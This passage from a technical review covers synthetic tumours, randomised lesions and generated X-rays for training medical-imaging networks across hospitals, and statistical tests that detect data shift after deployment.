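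A network trained only on these synthetic tumours outlined real ones with a Dice score of 59.8%, compared with 57.5% for the same design trained on 101 scans with real, hand-outlined tumours. The confidence intervals overlap widely, and training on real tumours worked slightly better with a larger type of network, so the two kinds of training data were about equally good. An earlier method of making artificial lesions scored 32.8%. In a separate comparison, leaving out the deformation step lowered the Dice score from 55.1% to 47.1%. Without very small tumours in training, sensitivity for small real tumours fell from 61.8% to 33.4%.

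The network trained on artificial tumours also raised fewer false alarms on healthy livers from three other collections. This may be mostly because it had learned from a wider range of healthy livers, rather than because of the tumours. Its training scans came from four collections, while the other network's came from one.

"Label-free" means that nobody outlined a tumour for training. The method still needed 116 CT scans with healthy livers, a network that could already outline the liver, and clinicians to help set the synthetic tumours' size, brightness and texture by comparing them with real ones. Simulating another disease would require a new program.

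### Tumours from a diffusion model

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable Tumor Synthesis*, replaced the hand-made texture with one that a network learns from real tumours. Their system, DiffTumor, has three stages. First, a network learns to compress and reconstruct CT scans, using 9,262 unlabelled scans. Then a diffusion model learns to generate tumours in this compressed form. During training, a program adds random noise to a real tumour, and the model learns to predict the noise from the tumour's outline and the surrounding healthy tissue. To make a new tumour, the model starts with pure noise inside an outline and removes the noise in four steps. In the third stage, the team inserts the synthetic tumours into healthy scans and trains a network to outline them.

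The diffusion model needs very few labels, and one annotated tumour seemed to be enough. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that small tumours look alike. When they showed three radiologists close-up images of liver, pancreas and kidney tumours under 2 cm, the radiologists identified the organ barely better than chance.

If small tumours look alike across organs, a model trained on one organ's tumours should be able to make tumours for another. The table gives sensitivity for small tumours in an organ that supplied no tumours for training.

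| Tumours from | Tested on | Real tumours | Hu's hand-modelled tumours | DiffTumor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | Pancreas | 0% | 56.3% | 56.3% |
| Liver | Kidney | 2.4% | 52.4% | 76.2% |
| Pancreas | Liver | 0.7% | 74.1% | 75.3% |
| Pancreas | Kidney | 0% | 52.4% | 71.4% |
| Kidney | Liver | 0.1% | 74.1% | 68.8% |
| Kidney | Pancreas | 0% | 56.3% | 61.6% |

The networks in the "real tumours" column were trained to find tumours in only one organ, so it is unsurprising that they almost completely failed in another. Both synthetic methods also used more than 100 healthy scans of the organ being tested. The fairer comparison is between the last two columns, where DiffTumor was clearly better for kidneys but not consistently better for the liver or pancreas.

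Chen and colleagues also tested a standard network on pancreatic tumours from another hospital, Johns Hopkins. The synthetic tumours raised its sensitivity by an average of 16.4 percentage points and its Dice score by 6.9.

### Random scanners and random lesions

Hu's and Chen's teams both tried to make synthetic tumours look real. Domain randomisation gives up realism and varies the training images so widely that a real scan should look like another variation.

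Synthetic brain MRI scans start from a label map, which records the tissue at each position (white matter, grey matter, fluid and so on) but not its brightness. A program gives each tissue a random brightness, then adds random noise, blur and uneven shading. White matter may be bright in one image and dark in the next, so a network has to rely on the shapes and positions of tissues instead of their brightness. Caselles-Ballester, Martínez-Heras and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *TimeLesSeg* to outline multiple sclerosis lesions. They generated 16,875 training examples from nine patients' label maps and hand-drawn lesion outlines. They argue that with enough variation, the training data covers any real type of scan and domain shift disappears.

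That argument covers only what the program varies. Roberts, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Pathology Randomization for Synthetic Priors and Zero-Shot Detection*, write the process that produces a scan x as

p(x, A, L, θ) = p(x | A, L, θ) × p(L | A) × p(A) × p(θ)

Here A is the healthy anatomy, L is the lesion (the paper uses a different letter) and θ is everything about the acquisition, such as contrast, resolution and noise. A new scanner changes θ, so training on many random values of θ prepares a network for acquisition shift. That network may still miss a stroke if every training lesion came from multiple sclerosis, because a new disease changes L. Preparing for new diseases requires training on random lesions. Neither kind of variation helps with annotation shift, because annotators at two hospitals can still disagree about where the same lesion ends.

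### How PathoDraw makes its training scans

PathoDraw, the system that Roberts and colleagues released in November 2026, randomises both the scanner and the lesion. It starts from 1,033 label maps of healthy young adults, which distinguish 56 kinds of tissue. Software made the maps from real MRI scans and people checked them, but training itself uses no real scans or outlines of real lesions.

For each training example, the program randomly warps a map and draws a lesion of one of three types. The first can appear anywhere in the brain, like a tumour. The second follows areas supplied by particular blood vessels, like a stroke. The third lies in the white matter beside the brain's fluid-filled spaces, like the damage seen in small-vessel disease. Sometimes the program combines types. It makes the shape by generating a smooth random pattern in the chosen area and keeping the parts with the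 highest values. It then overwrites the tissue labels inside the shape and may push the surrounding tissue aside.

Only then does the program choose the brightnesses. It often makes a lesion's brightness a mixture of two tissues in the same image:

lesion = (1 − f) × original tissue + f × fluid or grey matter

With f = 0.8, mixing white matter of brightness 200 with fluid of brightness 40 gives a lesion of brightness 72, darker than its surroundings. If the white matter is 80 and the fluid is 220, the lesion is 192, brighter than its surroundings. The same lesion can be dark in one type of scan and bright in another, as real lesions often are. For most other lesions, the program adjusts the brightness so that they are visible.

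The program also makes a healthy twin of each image from the same map, with the same brightnesses and noise but no lesion. Subtracting the twin from the image gives the lesion's exact effect on every point. The network learns to predict this difference, including whether the lesion brightens or darkens the tissue, and the healthy tissue that would have been there. For the twin, the correct difference is zero everywhere, so the network also learns not to flag unusual but healthy anatomy.

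### Detection at 37 sites

Roberts and colleagues tested PathoDraw on real scans from 37 sites without further training, which they call zero-shot detection. The scans covered strokes, gliomas (brain tumours), white matter lesions and PRES, a brain swelling often linked to high blood pressure. The scans used three MRI contrasts: T1, T2 and FLAIR, which darkens fluid so that many lesions stand out as bright spots.

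The table gives the average Dice score. The control network had the same design and the same random brightnesses, but its training images had no lesions. It had not learned to predict a difference, so the team scored each point by how far its brightness was from the typical value for its tissue. The last column gives the better score from two published detectors, FAE and DISYRE, which train on real healthy scans and need a separate network for each contrast.

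| Disease and contrast | PathoDraw | Control without lesions | Best published detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke, T1 | 0.369 | 0.184 | 0.386 |
| Glioma, T1 | 0.537 | 0.228 | 0.437 |
| Glioma, FLAIR | 0.622 | 0.494 | – |
| Glioma, T2 | 0.657 | 0.462 | 0.646 |
| White matter lesions, FLAIR | 0.259 | 0.255 | – |
| White matter lesions, T1 | 0.229 | 0.072 | 0.130 |
| PRES, FLAIR | 0.225 | 0.205 | – |

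Training on drawn lesions roughly doubled the score for strokes on T1 and more than doubled it for gliomas. For white matter lesions on FLAIR, the score rose by only 0.004, which is well within chance (p = 0.45). These lesions already appear as bright spots, so looking for unusual brightness works about as well as anything the network learned. Baugh and colleagues also note that simply thresholding FLAIR scans can beat some neural networks. On T1, where the same patients' lesions are hard to see, PathoDraw scored three times as high as the control.

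Both networks trained with random contrasts, so the control measures the benefit of the lesions but not of the random contrasts. The glioma scans give some evidence about contrast, because the same patients had all three types of scan and one network scored from 0.537 to 0.657 across them. Roberts and colleagues do not report scores for each site, so the test shows that PathoDraw can work on scans from many hospitals, but not how much its accuracy varies between them.

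### The best threshold and a usable one

Calculating a Dice score requires a threshold above which the network marks a point as abnormal. For the table above, the team chose the threshold that gave the highest average score on each set of test scans. They did this for every method, following the rules of an existing benchmark, so the comparison is fair. But a hospital could not choose its threshold this way without first outlining the lesions it wants the network to find, so the scores are upper limits.

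Roberts and colleagues also set thresholds using only healthy people's scans, which a hospital could do. They chose thresholds to match the share of healthy tissue each published detector wrongly flags, 0.82% for FAE and 0.12% for DISYRE. The table gives Dice scores on T1 scans.

| Disease | PathoDraw, best threshold | PathoDraw at 0.82% | FAE at 0.82% | PathoDraw at 0.12% | DISYRE at 0.12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
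| Stroke | 0.369 | 0.364 | 0.166 | 0.269 | 0.384 |
| Glioma | 0.537 | 0.423 | 0.437 | 0.160 | 0.264 |
| White matter lesions | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.016 | 0.102 | 0.109 |

At the looser setting, PathoDraw stays close to its best scores except on gliomas. But this setting allows false alarms in 0.82% of the brain, which is about 10 ml in a 1,200 ml brain, or twice the volume of the median stroke lesion in the test set. At the stricter setting, PathoDraw's glioma score drops to less than a third of its best, and DISYRE does better on both strokes and gliomas. PathoDraw's advantage over detectors built for a single contrast therefore depends on how many false alarms a hospital will accept.

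### What the network learned from the drawn lesions

Roberts and colleagues also trained the same network on real healthy scans with patches pasted in from other people's scans, similar to Tan's method but without blending. They compared the two kinds of training on all available test cases, so the scores differ slightly from those above.

| Disease and contrast | Drawn lesions | Pasted patches |
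|---|---|---|
| Stroke, T1 | 0.336 | 0.261 |
| Glioma, T1 | 0.539 | 0.585 |
| Glioma, T2 | 0.653 | 0.676 |
| White matter lesions, T1 | 0.239 | 0.075 |

Training on pasted patches worked better for gliomas, while drawn lesions worked better for strokes and white matter lesions. Roberts and colleagues suggest that on T1 and T2 scans a glioma looks largely like near-normal tissue in the wrong place, which is what a pasted patch is. A stroke cavity has a brightness that healthy tissue does not have, so training on patches of healthy brain prepares a network poorly to find one. The networks seem to learn the kinds of abnormality in their training examples rather than a general concept of disease. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the network trained on real scans also had no random contrasts.

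By a measure of three-dimensional shape, 86–93% of the real lesions were similar to at least one lesion drawn by PathoDraw, compared with 49–74% for random blobs. The network's remaining errors come mainly from brightness. PathoDraw gives all the fluid in a space the same average brightness, but real fluid is darker in the middle than near the walls. The network often flags the dark centre as abnormal, and this dark fluid made up most of the falsely flagged volume on FLAIR scans of white matter lesions and PRES. The network also labels parts of gliomas as healthy cortex, the brain's outer layer, because their brightness is similar.

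## Does pretraining on synthetic abnormalities help a model at a new hospital?

PathoDraw goes from drawn lesions to real patients without fine-tuning on labelled real images. A developer who has some of those images can instead pretrain on synthetic ones and then fine-tune on the real ones. Pretraining is meant to teach the network what disease looks like under many conditions, so that it relies less on features specific to the one hospital that supplied the labels.

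The synthetic images can come from two procedures. In self-supervised pretraining, a program plants abnormalities in healthy images and the network learns to recognise them without human labels. In supervised pretraining on generated images, an image generator draws a whole X-ray from a written description, such as "enlarged heart, no pneumonia", which also serves as the label. There is direct evidence that generated X-rays help at other hospitals, but the evidence for planted abnormalities is mostly indirect.

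### Counting planted lesions

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervised Multi-class Pre-training*, pretrained networks on healthy images alone. They cut small patches out of healthy images, distorted the patches' colour and brightness, and pasted them into other healthy images. Each training image received zero, one, two or three patches, and the network learned to classify images by the number of patches. To tell these four classes apart, the network has to detect small local irregularities, although the classes don't correspond to real diseases.

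The training also pulls the features of images in the same class together. For an image x with n patches, it adds ‖f(x) − cₙ‖² to the loss, where f(x) is the image's feature vector and cₙ is the average feature vector for that class at the start of training. Healthy images should therefore form a tight cluster, with diseased images outside it.

After pretraining, the team trained a standard anomaly detector called IGD on healthy images and tested it on real disease. The table gives its AUROC after three kinds of pretraining.

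| Test images | Everyday photographs | Earlier self-supervised method | Planted lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel polyps, Hyper-Kvasir | 0.939 | 0.972 | 0.995 |
| Bowel polyps, second collection | 0.787 | 0.837 | 0.851 |
| Glaucoma | 0.796 | 0.874 | 0.908 |
| COVID-19 on chest X-rays | 0.699 | 0.746 | 0.872 |

The planted lesions account for only part of this improvement. When the team tested another detector, PaDiM, adding the lesions to the earlier method without changing its loss gave about a third of the total gain on Hyper-Kvasir and glaucoma, and the new loss gave the rest. The large gain on COVID-19 also depended on the detector, since PaDiM improved only from 0.614 to 0.658.

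Tian and colleagues trained and tested within each collection, so their results do not show what happens at a new hospital. A direct test would pretrain a network on planted lesions, fine-tune it at one hospital, test it at another, and compare it with the same network without the pretraining. The tight cluster could even be a disadvantage at a new hospital. If a new scanner changes every image, healthy patients may fall outside the cluster too, and the detector would flag them.

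### Planted tumours on unfamiliar scans

Closer evidence comes from *FreeTumor*, a system that adds synthetic tumours to CT scans. Wu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) collected 161,310 scans from 33 public sources, but only 2.3% of the scans had outlined tumours. They trained a generator to turn healthy tissue into tumour, then trained a network to outline both real and synthetic tumours.

On 12 collections, training with planted tumours raised the network's Dice score by an average of 6.7 percentage points over training only on real tumours. The team also ran six tests in which the network was trained on one collection's real tumours and applied to another collection without fine-tuning. The average gain in these tests was 12.3 points, and the largest was 22.9 points, for a network trained on one collection of liver tumours and applied to another.

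The extra scans might have helped by showing the network more varied anatomy, whether or not they contained tumours. An earlier paper about the system, *FreeTumor* (Wu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), reports that increasing the training set from about 900 scans to 11,000 without planting any tumours raised the average Dice score only from 67.9% to 68.5%. With planted tumours, it reached 76.8%. But this comparison used the same collections for training and testing, so it does not show how much extra anatomy helps on unfamiliar scans.

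FreeTumor is also not an example of pretraining, because its network is trained on real and synthetic tumours at the same time. The six transfers represent a move to a new hospital only if the 33 sources included no scans from the target collections.

### Half a million generated X-rays

In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) tested whether pretraining on generated chest X-rays helps a model at a new hospital, a test that is missing for planted lesions. They generated the X-rays with RoentGen-v2, a version of the general-purpose image generator Stable Diffusion that they fine-tuned on about 68,000 X-rays and reports from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection.

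To make the synthetic set, the team took the radiologist's conclusion from each training report and combined it with both sexes and four racial or ethnic groups, which gave eight descriptions per report. They also varied the patient's age by up to five years. Other networks then estimated the age, sex and race in each generated X-ray, and the team discarded images that still did not match the description after repeated attempts. This left 565,154 images, each with the disease labels of the original report.

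They used these images and 66,760 real ones from Boston to train networks in four ways. The table gives the AUROC on four outside collections, averaged over the available labels. None of the networks trained on real images from these collections.

| Training images | Boston (source) | Stanford | NIH | Spain | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.772 | 0.700 | 0.661 | 0.721 | 0.641 |
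| Synthetic only | 0.756 | 0.715 | – | 0.753 | 0.635 |
| Real and synthetic mixed | 0.770 | 0.730 | 0.696 | 0.753 | 0.641 |
| Synthetic first, then real | 0.798 | 0.732 | 0.726 | 0.781 | 0.683 |

Pretraining on synthetic images and then fine-tuning on real ones gave the highest score in every column, although it tied with mixing at Stanford. Compared with training on real images alone, it raised the AUROC by 0.026 in Boston and by an average of 0.050 elsewhere. This narrowed the gap between the Boston score and the average elsewhere by about a quarter, from 0.091 to 0.068. Some of the remaining gap may come from harder images or noisier labels.

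### What one hospital's images can teach about others

These gains are surprising because all the X-rays used to train RoentGen-v2 came from one hospital in Boston. Its images combine what it learned from those X-rays, what Stable Diffusion had learned from ordinary pictures, and random noise. None of these shows how a scanner in Spain renders a lung. The synthetic images must have helped the network use the Boston data better, or passed on something useful from Stable Diffusion's earlier training.

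Balancing the synthetic patients by sex and race may have helped, but there is little sign that it was the main reason for the improvement. About 68% of the real training patients were white, so a network could have learned chance links between race and disease. In the synthetic set, each report appeared with every combination of sex and race, apart from the discarded images. If removing those links were the main reason, performance should have become more even across these groups. In Boston, the gap in AUROC between the best- and worst-served groups by sex and race was 0.149 both before and after. At Stanford it fell from 0.051 to 0.038, with overlapping confidence intervals.

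Results by sex and age were also mixed. The gap narrowed from 0.210 to 0.168 at the NIH but widened from 0.295 to 0.315 in Spain. The generator had balanced sex and race but kept the age distribution close to the original.

Another possibility is that the generator reproduces lungs and disease better than it reproduces Boston's subtle processing traces. A network trained on its images would then have fewer local cues to rely on. This would explain why the synthetic-only network did worse than the real-only network in Boston but better at Stanford and in Spain. Moroianu and colleagues did not test this directly, but they could have trained a network to identify an X-ray's department or machine and compared its accuracy on real and generated images.

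The simplest explanation is that the network saw more varied examples. Eight synthetic X-rays generated from the same report show different bodies with the same findings, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual patients. Pretraining on a similar number of heavily altered real X-rays would show whether the generator adds anything beyond variety.

Other experiments suggest that a generator works better when it has learned from more hospitals. In FreeTumor (2024), Wu and colleagues used two versions of their generator to add synthetic tumours to all 11,000 scans. The final Dice score was 73.8% when the generator had trained on only the 900 scans with real tumours, and 76.8% when it had trained on all 11,000.

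A generator can also reduce a model's accuracy when it is used on images it wasn't designed for. When Wu and colleagues used Hu's hand-modelled liver tumours across their much larger collection in 2025, the Dice score on real liver tumours fell from 60.2% to 52.8%.

### A generator trained on eight collections

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2025) built ChexGen, an X-ray generator described in *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography*. They first trained it on about 960,000 X-rays in eight public collections from the United States, Spain, Brazil, Vietnam and Australia. Most of these collections have disease labels but no usable reports, so the team used a language model to turn the labels into short descriptions. They then refined the generator on 45,000 Boston X-rays with real reports.

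They first added two generated images for each real Boston image and compared ChexGen with the original RoentGen, which had been trained only on Boston data. ChexGen's images raised the AUROC from 0.780 to 0.801 in Boston and from 0.708 to 0.734 on X-rays of adults in Vietnam. RoentGen's images raised it only to 0.785 and 0.712, and neither gain was statistically significant. Mixing in RoentGen-v2's images had not helped in Vietnam either.

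Training the generator on many hospitals may have helped here, but ChexGen also had a newer design and far more training images. Its training set included 7,728 X-rays of Vietnamese children, so Vietnam was not completely new to it. Wider training data also makes external validation harder. The NIH, Stanford and Spanish collections cannot serve as fair external tests for a network pretrained on ChexGen's images, because the generator was trained on them.

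Pooling data from several hospitals could also introduce a shortcut. If pneumonia is much more common at one hospital, a generator may learn to draw pneumonia with that hospital's markers and contrast. A network trained on those images would learn the same association between hospital and disease that misled Zech's pooled network. Refining ChexGen on Boston images alone may have reduced this risk, but Ji and colleagues did not measure it.

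ChexGen can also draw an abnormality inside a given outline, which is closer to planting a lesion. Ji and colleagues used this to make extra training images for a network that outlines the air around a collapsed lung. The Dice score on affected patients rose by 0.08 on both test collections, from 0.34 to 0.42 on the source collection and from 0.28 to 0.36 on an outside collection of 19,237 X-rays.

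### How many real labels does pretraining save?

Ji and colleagues also pretrained a network on ChexGen's images. They generated up to five images for each of the 45,000 Boston reports, then fine-tuned the pretrained network on different amounts of real data. The table compares this with pretraining on everyday photographs.

| Real images for fine-tuning | AUROC, photographs first | AUROC, generated X-rays first |
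|---|---|---|
| Boston, 1% (about 450) | 0.591 | 0.786 |
| Boston, all 45,000 | 0.781 | 0.818 |
| Two Chinese hospitals, 1 per disease | 0.557 | 0.648 |
| Two Chinese hospitals, 10 per disease | 0.678 | 0.716 |

In the first row, 450 real images with pretraining gave a slightly better result than all 45,000 without it. The information in the other 99% still reached the network through the generator, because ChexGen had already trained on all 45,000 X-rays and their reports, and the generated images inherited their labels. The result therefore doesn't show that those images were unnecessary. Moroianu and colleagues' finding that fewer than 10,000 real images could match the full set has the same limitation.

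The Chinese results are more relevant to a hospital that wants to adapt an imported network, because the new labels came from the hospitals where the team tested it. With ten examples of each of 19 diseases, pretraining on generated X-rays raised the AUROC by 0.038. With one example of each, the gain was 0.091, but the resulting AUROC of 0.648 is still too low to be of much use. Because the team fine-tuned the network on local images, this experiment measures how quickly it adapts to a new hospital, not how well it works there without adaptation.

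The comparison with everyday photographs also omits the obvious alternative of pretraining directly on the 960,000 real X-rays used to build the generator. Hospitals can already download networks pretrained on real X-rays, so networks pretrained on ChexGen's images would have to perform better to justify the extra step of generating them.

### Pretrain first or mix?

In Moroianu's experiments, pretraining on synthetic images and then fine-tuning on real ones worked better than training on a mix of the two. In the 2024 FreeTumor experiments on outlining tumours, training on the mix worked better.

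| Training | Average Dice score |
|---|---|
| Real tumours only | 67.9% |
| Synthetic tumours only | 60.6% |
| Synthetic first, then real | 72.7% |
| Real and synthetic mixed | 76.8% |

Where the models were tested does not explain the disagreement. Wu and colleagues tested only on the three collections that supplied their real tumours, but in Moroianu's study, pretraining also beat mixing in Boston, where the real images came from.

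A more likely reason is the share of real images in the mixture. Moroianu and colleagues added 565,154 synthetic images to 66,760 real ones, so about 11% were real. Their mixed network performed much like the synthetic-only one at the NIH, in Spain and in Vietnam, which would be expected if the synthetic images had outweighed the real ones in training. FreeTumor's data would have been about 8% real, but Wu and colleagues repeated the real scans until they matched the synthetic ones in number.

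The number of real images matters too. Fine-tuning on 66,760 X-rays gives a network plenty of patients to learn from. Wu and colleagues had only about 900 scans, including 131 of livers, so a network fine-tuned on those scans alone could overfit and forget what it had learned from the synthetic tumours. Mixing real and synthetic scans works like replay, because the synthetic cases stay in the training set throughout.

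A network with a single weight shows how these two factors interact. Suppose the best value for real patients is 1.0, but synthetic images are imperfect and lead to 0.8. Real images lead to 1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of s because the sample is limited. If a share r of the images is real and both kinds affect the weight equally, it settles at r times the real-image value plus (1 − r) × 0.8. Its average squared error is

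(1 − r)² × 0.2² + r² × s²

The table gives this error for a large real dataset (s = 0.05) and a small one (s = 0.2).

| Share of real images | Large real dataset | Small real dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (mixed) | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| 50% (mixed) | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| 100% (end of fine-tuning) | 0.003 | 0.040 |

Fine-tuning is best and the 10% mixture is worst when the real dataset is large, but an even mixture is best when it is small. This matches both papers. However, the example is too simple to show why pretraining helps, because complete fine-tuning erases every trace of the synthetic data, whereas a real network keeps some of what it learned earlier.

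The quality of the synthetic labels may also matter. FreeTumor adds synthetic tumours to real scans, so the surroundings are real and each tumour's outline is known exactly. It also discards a tumour if a network trained on real ones recognises less than 70% of it. RoentGen-v2 generates the whole image, and its filter checks the patient's age, sex and race but not the disease. A network trained on real X-rays detected five findings with an average AUROC of 0.81 on the generated images, compared with 0.88 on real ones. Some generated X-rays probably do not show the disease in their label. Such errors do less damage if the model being trained finishes its training on real images.

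In Moroianu's comparison, the mixed network also started from weights pretrained on everyday photographs, while the network for synthetic pretraining started from random weights. This probably did not decide the result, since pretraining on photographs should normally help. A cleaner experiment would give both networks the same starting weights and number of training steps, and vary the share of real images in the mixture.

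### Synthetic patient records

Hospitals could also share synthetic patient records when privacy rules prevent them from sharing real ones. *Evaluation of the Applicability of Synthetic Data* (Jang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested this for predicting whether patients would survive seven years after a colorectal cancer diagnosis. The study used 30,683 synthetic patients, based on records from three Korean cancer centres, and 2,170 real patients from a fourth hospital.

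The models were boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. They used 12 variables that both datasets contained. To fine-tune a model, the team kept the trees trained on synthetic data unchanged and added new ones trained on the hospital's patients. The team compared the fine-tuned models with models trained only on the hospital's patients, in 12 combinations of algorithm, sampling method and training goal.

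Without fine-tuning, models trained on synthetic patients had a lower area under the precision–recall curve than the local models in most combinations, and none was significantly better. With fine-tuning, they had a higher area than the local models in eight of the 12 combinations, and the difference was significant in four. The best result was 0.539, a gain of 0.147.

That gain came from a combination that left the local model short of data, because it balanced the classes by discarding most of the survivors from a training set of only about 1,300 patients. Pretraining can make up for such a shortage, but the result does not show that it would improve the best possible local model. Restricting the local models to the 12 shared variables also held them back, since the hospital had recorded 48.

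The synthetic patients differed from the real ones in ways that are hard to attribute to the move between hospitals.

| | Synthetic patients | Real patients |
|---|---|---|
| Died within seven years | 6.3% | 19.9% |
| Adenocarcinoma | 55.6% | 97.2% |
| Cancer had grown around nerves | 0.7% | 29.4% |
| No chemotherapy after surgery | 74.8% | 27.1% |

Nearly all colorectal cancers are adenocarcinomas, so the 55.6% figure probably reflects an error in generating or coding the data. The poor transfer could therefore come from faulty synthetic records, real differences between the hospitals, or both. Training a model on the three centres' real records and testing it at the fourth hospital would separate these causes, but such records are hard to share, which is why the synthetic dataset exists.

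### Pretraining on real images instead

Developers used unlabelled real images to prepare networks for new hospitals before large image generators became available. REMEDIS, the method in *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision*, takes a network trained on everyday photographs, trains it further on unlabelled medical images through self-supervision, and then fine-tunes it on labelled ones. At new sites, it needed 1% to 33% of the retraining data to match a strong conventional network retrained on all of it. As with pretraining on generated images, fewer local labels were needed, but some were still required.

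A more recent example is the comparison of eight networks on children's X-rays. RAD-DINO is a version of DINOv2, a general image network, with further training on real chest X-rays. It did much better than DINOv2 on children when the features stayed frozen, and somewhat better after full fine-tuning. Such pretraining does not guarantee good results, since BioViL-T had also learned from chest X-rays and scored lowest of the eight with frozen features.

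Planted tumours improved tumour outlining more than self-supervised pretraining on real scans did. In the 2024 experiments, pretraining a network on unlabelled CT scans raised its Dice score by less than one point, to 68.7%, while FreeTumor reached 76.8%. In the six transfers between collections in 2025, FreeTumor beat the best competing method by an average of 7.9 points. The competing methods included three networks pretrained on unlabelled CT scans.

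Wu and colleagues attribute this to the number of tumours available in the main round of training. On one collection of liver scans, the pretrained networks had only 22 labelled scans for fine-tuning, while FreeTumor could use 19,571 scans with real or planted tumours. A network can learn what a liver looks like from unlabelled scans, but not which spots are cancer.

More real data also does not necessarily remove information about the hospital from a network's features. The pathology models whose features revealed the hospital more accurately than the tissue were trained on very large collections of slides. A common self-supervised task, in which a network must recognise that two altered images are copies of the same original, helps to explain this. The hospital's stain is a useful clue in this task unless the alterations hide it. Random contrasts like those in PathoDraw remove such clues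 by design, while a generator that imitates real images may reproduce them.

Fine-tuning can make features less stable across hospitals, even if pretraining made them stable. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* found this for a network that was already stable across different kinds of scan, and feature distortion is a likely reason. In the RoentGen-v2 results, however, a network pretrained on synthetic images and then fine-tuned on real Boston images scored higher at Stanford, in Spain and in Vietnam than a network trained only on synthetic images. The two networks started from different weights, so the comparison is not exact, but there is no sign that fine-tuning in Boston made the network worse elsewhere.

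The fine-tuning set in that experiment was large, and it came from the same hospital as the generator's training images. A hospital that fine-tunes the network on only 50 of its own X-rays could lose much of what pretraining provided. Training the last layer first may help preserve it, but Moroianu and colleagues did not try this.

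## How can a hospital tell that its data have shifted, and that the model is now worse?

A hospital that uses a diagnostic model needs to check whether its data have changed and whether the model has become less accurate. Guan and colleagues call these checks data monitoring and model monitoring. Data monitoring needs only the images or records, so a busy hospital can do it within days. Model monitoring ideally compares the model's outputs with correct diagnoses, which may take months to arrive.

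A hospital needs to check for both data shift and a drop in accuracy, because either can happen without the other. A new scanner may change every image without making any of them harder for the model to classify. Accuracy can also fall while the images stay the same. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) calls this concept drift and lists new medical guidelines among its causes. If radiologists adopt a stricter definition of pneumonia, the X-rays look the same, so comparing old ones with new ones cannot reveal the change.

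### Comparing old data with new

Data monitoring usually has three steps:

1. Compress each image or record into a short list of numbers.
2. Compare the numbers for a reference sample, such as the patients used to validate the model, with those for recent patients.
3. Raise an alarm if the difference is too large to be a likely result of chance.

Compression is useful because an image can have hundreds of thousands of pixels, and statistical tests lose power when they compare that many numbers at once. One option is an autoencoder, a network trained to reduce an image to a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. Another is the diagnostic model's own outputs, such as its probabilities for 14 findings on a chest X-ray. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call this black-box shift detection, because it needs the model's outputs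 but not its weights.

A common measure for the second step is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a similarity k between two patients, which is 1 if their numbers are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ)

Here σ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. For m old patients x and n new patients x′, the squared MMD is

MMD² = Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)/[m(m − 1)] + Σ k(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ)/[n(n − 1)] − 2 Σ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)/(mn)

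where the first two sums leave out each patient's similarity to themselves. In words, it is the average similarity among old patients, plus the average similarity among new patients, minus twice the average similarity between old and new. If nothing has changed, a new patient resembles an old one as much as two old ones resemble each other, and the terms roughly cancel.

Suppose a model gives two old patients scores of 0.1 and 0.3, and two new patients 0.7 and 0.9. With σ = 0.5, the similarity is 0.92 within each pair and averages 0.49 between the pairs, so MMD² = 0.92 + 0.92 − 2 × 0.49 = 0.86.

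To judge whether 0.86 is unusual, a program shuffles the patients between the two groups many times and recalculates MMD² each time. The p-value is the share of groupings that give a value at least as high as the real grouping does. Four patients can form two pairs in only three ways. The real grouping gives the highest value, 0.86, and the other two give −0.45 and −0.41. The p-value is therefore 1/3, the lowest that three groupings allow, so four patients can never trigger an alarm at the usual 5% level.

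### Training a classifier to tell old from new

A hospital can instead train a second network to tell old images from new ones, using half of the images for training and the other half for testing. If nothing has changed, the network should be right about half the time. On 200 test images, 115 correct answers (57.5%) would be enough to raise an alarm at the 5% level. The images that the network most confidently identifies as new can help staff work out what has changed.

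In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these approaches on handwritten digits and everyday photographs. They altered the data by, for example, adding noise to the images, rotating them or removing some of the images in one class. The table gives the share of these shifts that each approach detected. For the model's outputs and the autoencoder, the test compared each number separately.

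| Recent images | Model's outputs | Autoencoder | Old-or-new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 18% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 38% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 55% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 69% | 67% |

The model's own outputs worked best, and a hospital already has them. The classifier did worst with few images because it had to learn the difference from half of them.

The classifier has worked better on medical images, however. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, used 130,486 retinal photographs and a model that grades eye damage caused by diabetes. They simulated a model approved on a varied population and then used mainly on one kind of patient or image. No single image is unusual in such a case, so a program that looks for outliers would miss the shift.

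With 500 images for training and 500 for testing, the classifier always detected shifts in image quality and in the presence of other illnesses. A version of MMD with a learned similarity measure was as good at detecting shifts in other illnesses but much worse at detecting shifts in image quality. Only the classifier could detect a change in the ratio of men to women, and it did so 79% of the time even with 30,000 training images.

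Missing the shift in patients' sex would have mattered little, because the grading model's sensitivity was 66% for both women and men. Its sensitivity varied by ethnicity, from 50% to 79%, though the groups at both extremes were small. Shifts towards ethnic groups that were rare in the original data were easier to detect than a shift towards the largest group.

### How many patients, and how many false alarms

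Detecting a shift can take so many images that the alarm comes too late to be useful. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, near Toronto. They simulated shifts by replacing part of a normal sample with patients of one type, then compared it with another sample using MMD on combined autoencoder features and model outputs. With 500 images per sample, they could not detect an increase in male patients even after replacing half of the sample with men. With 4,000, they detected it once they had replaced 40%. A small hospital might need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays.

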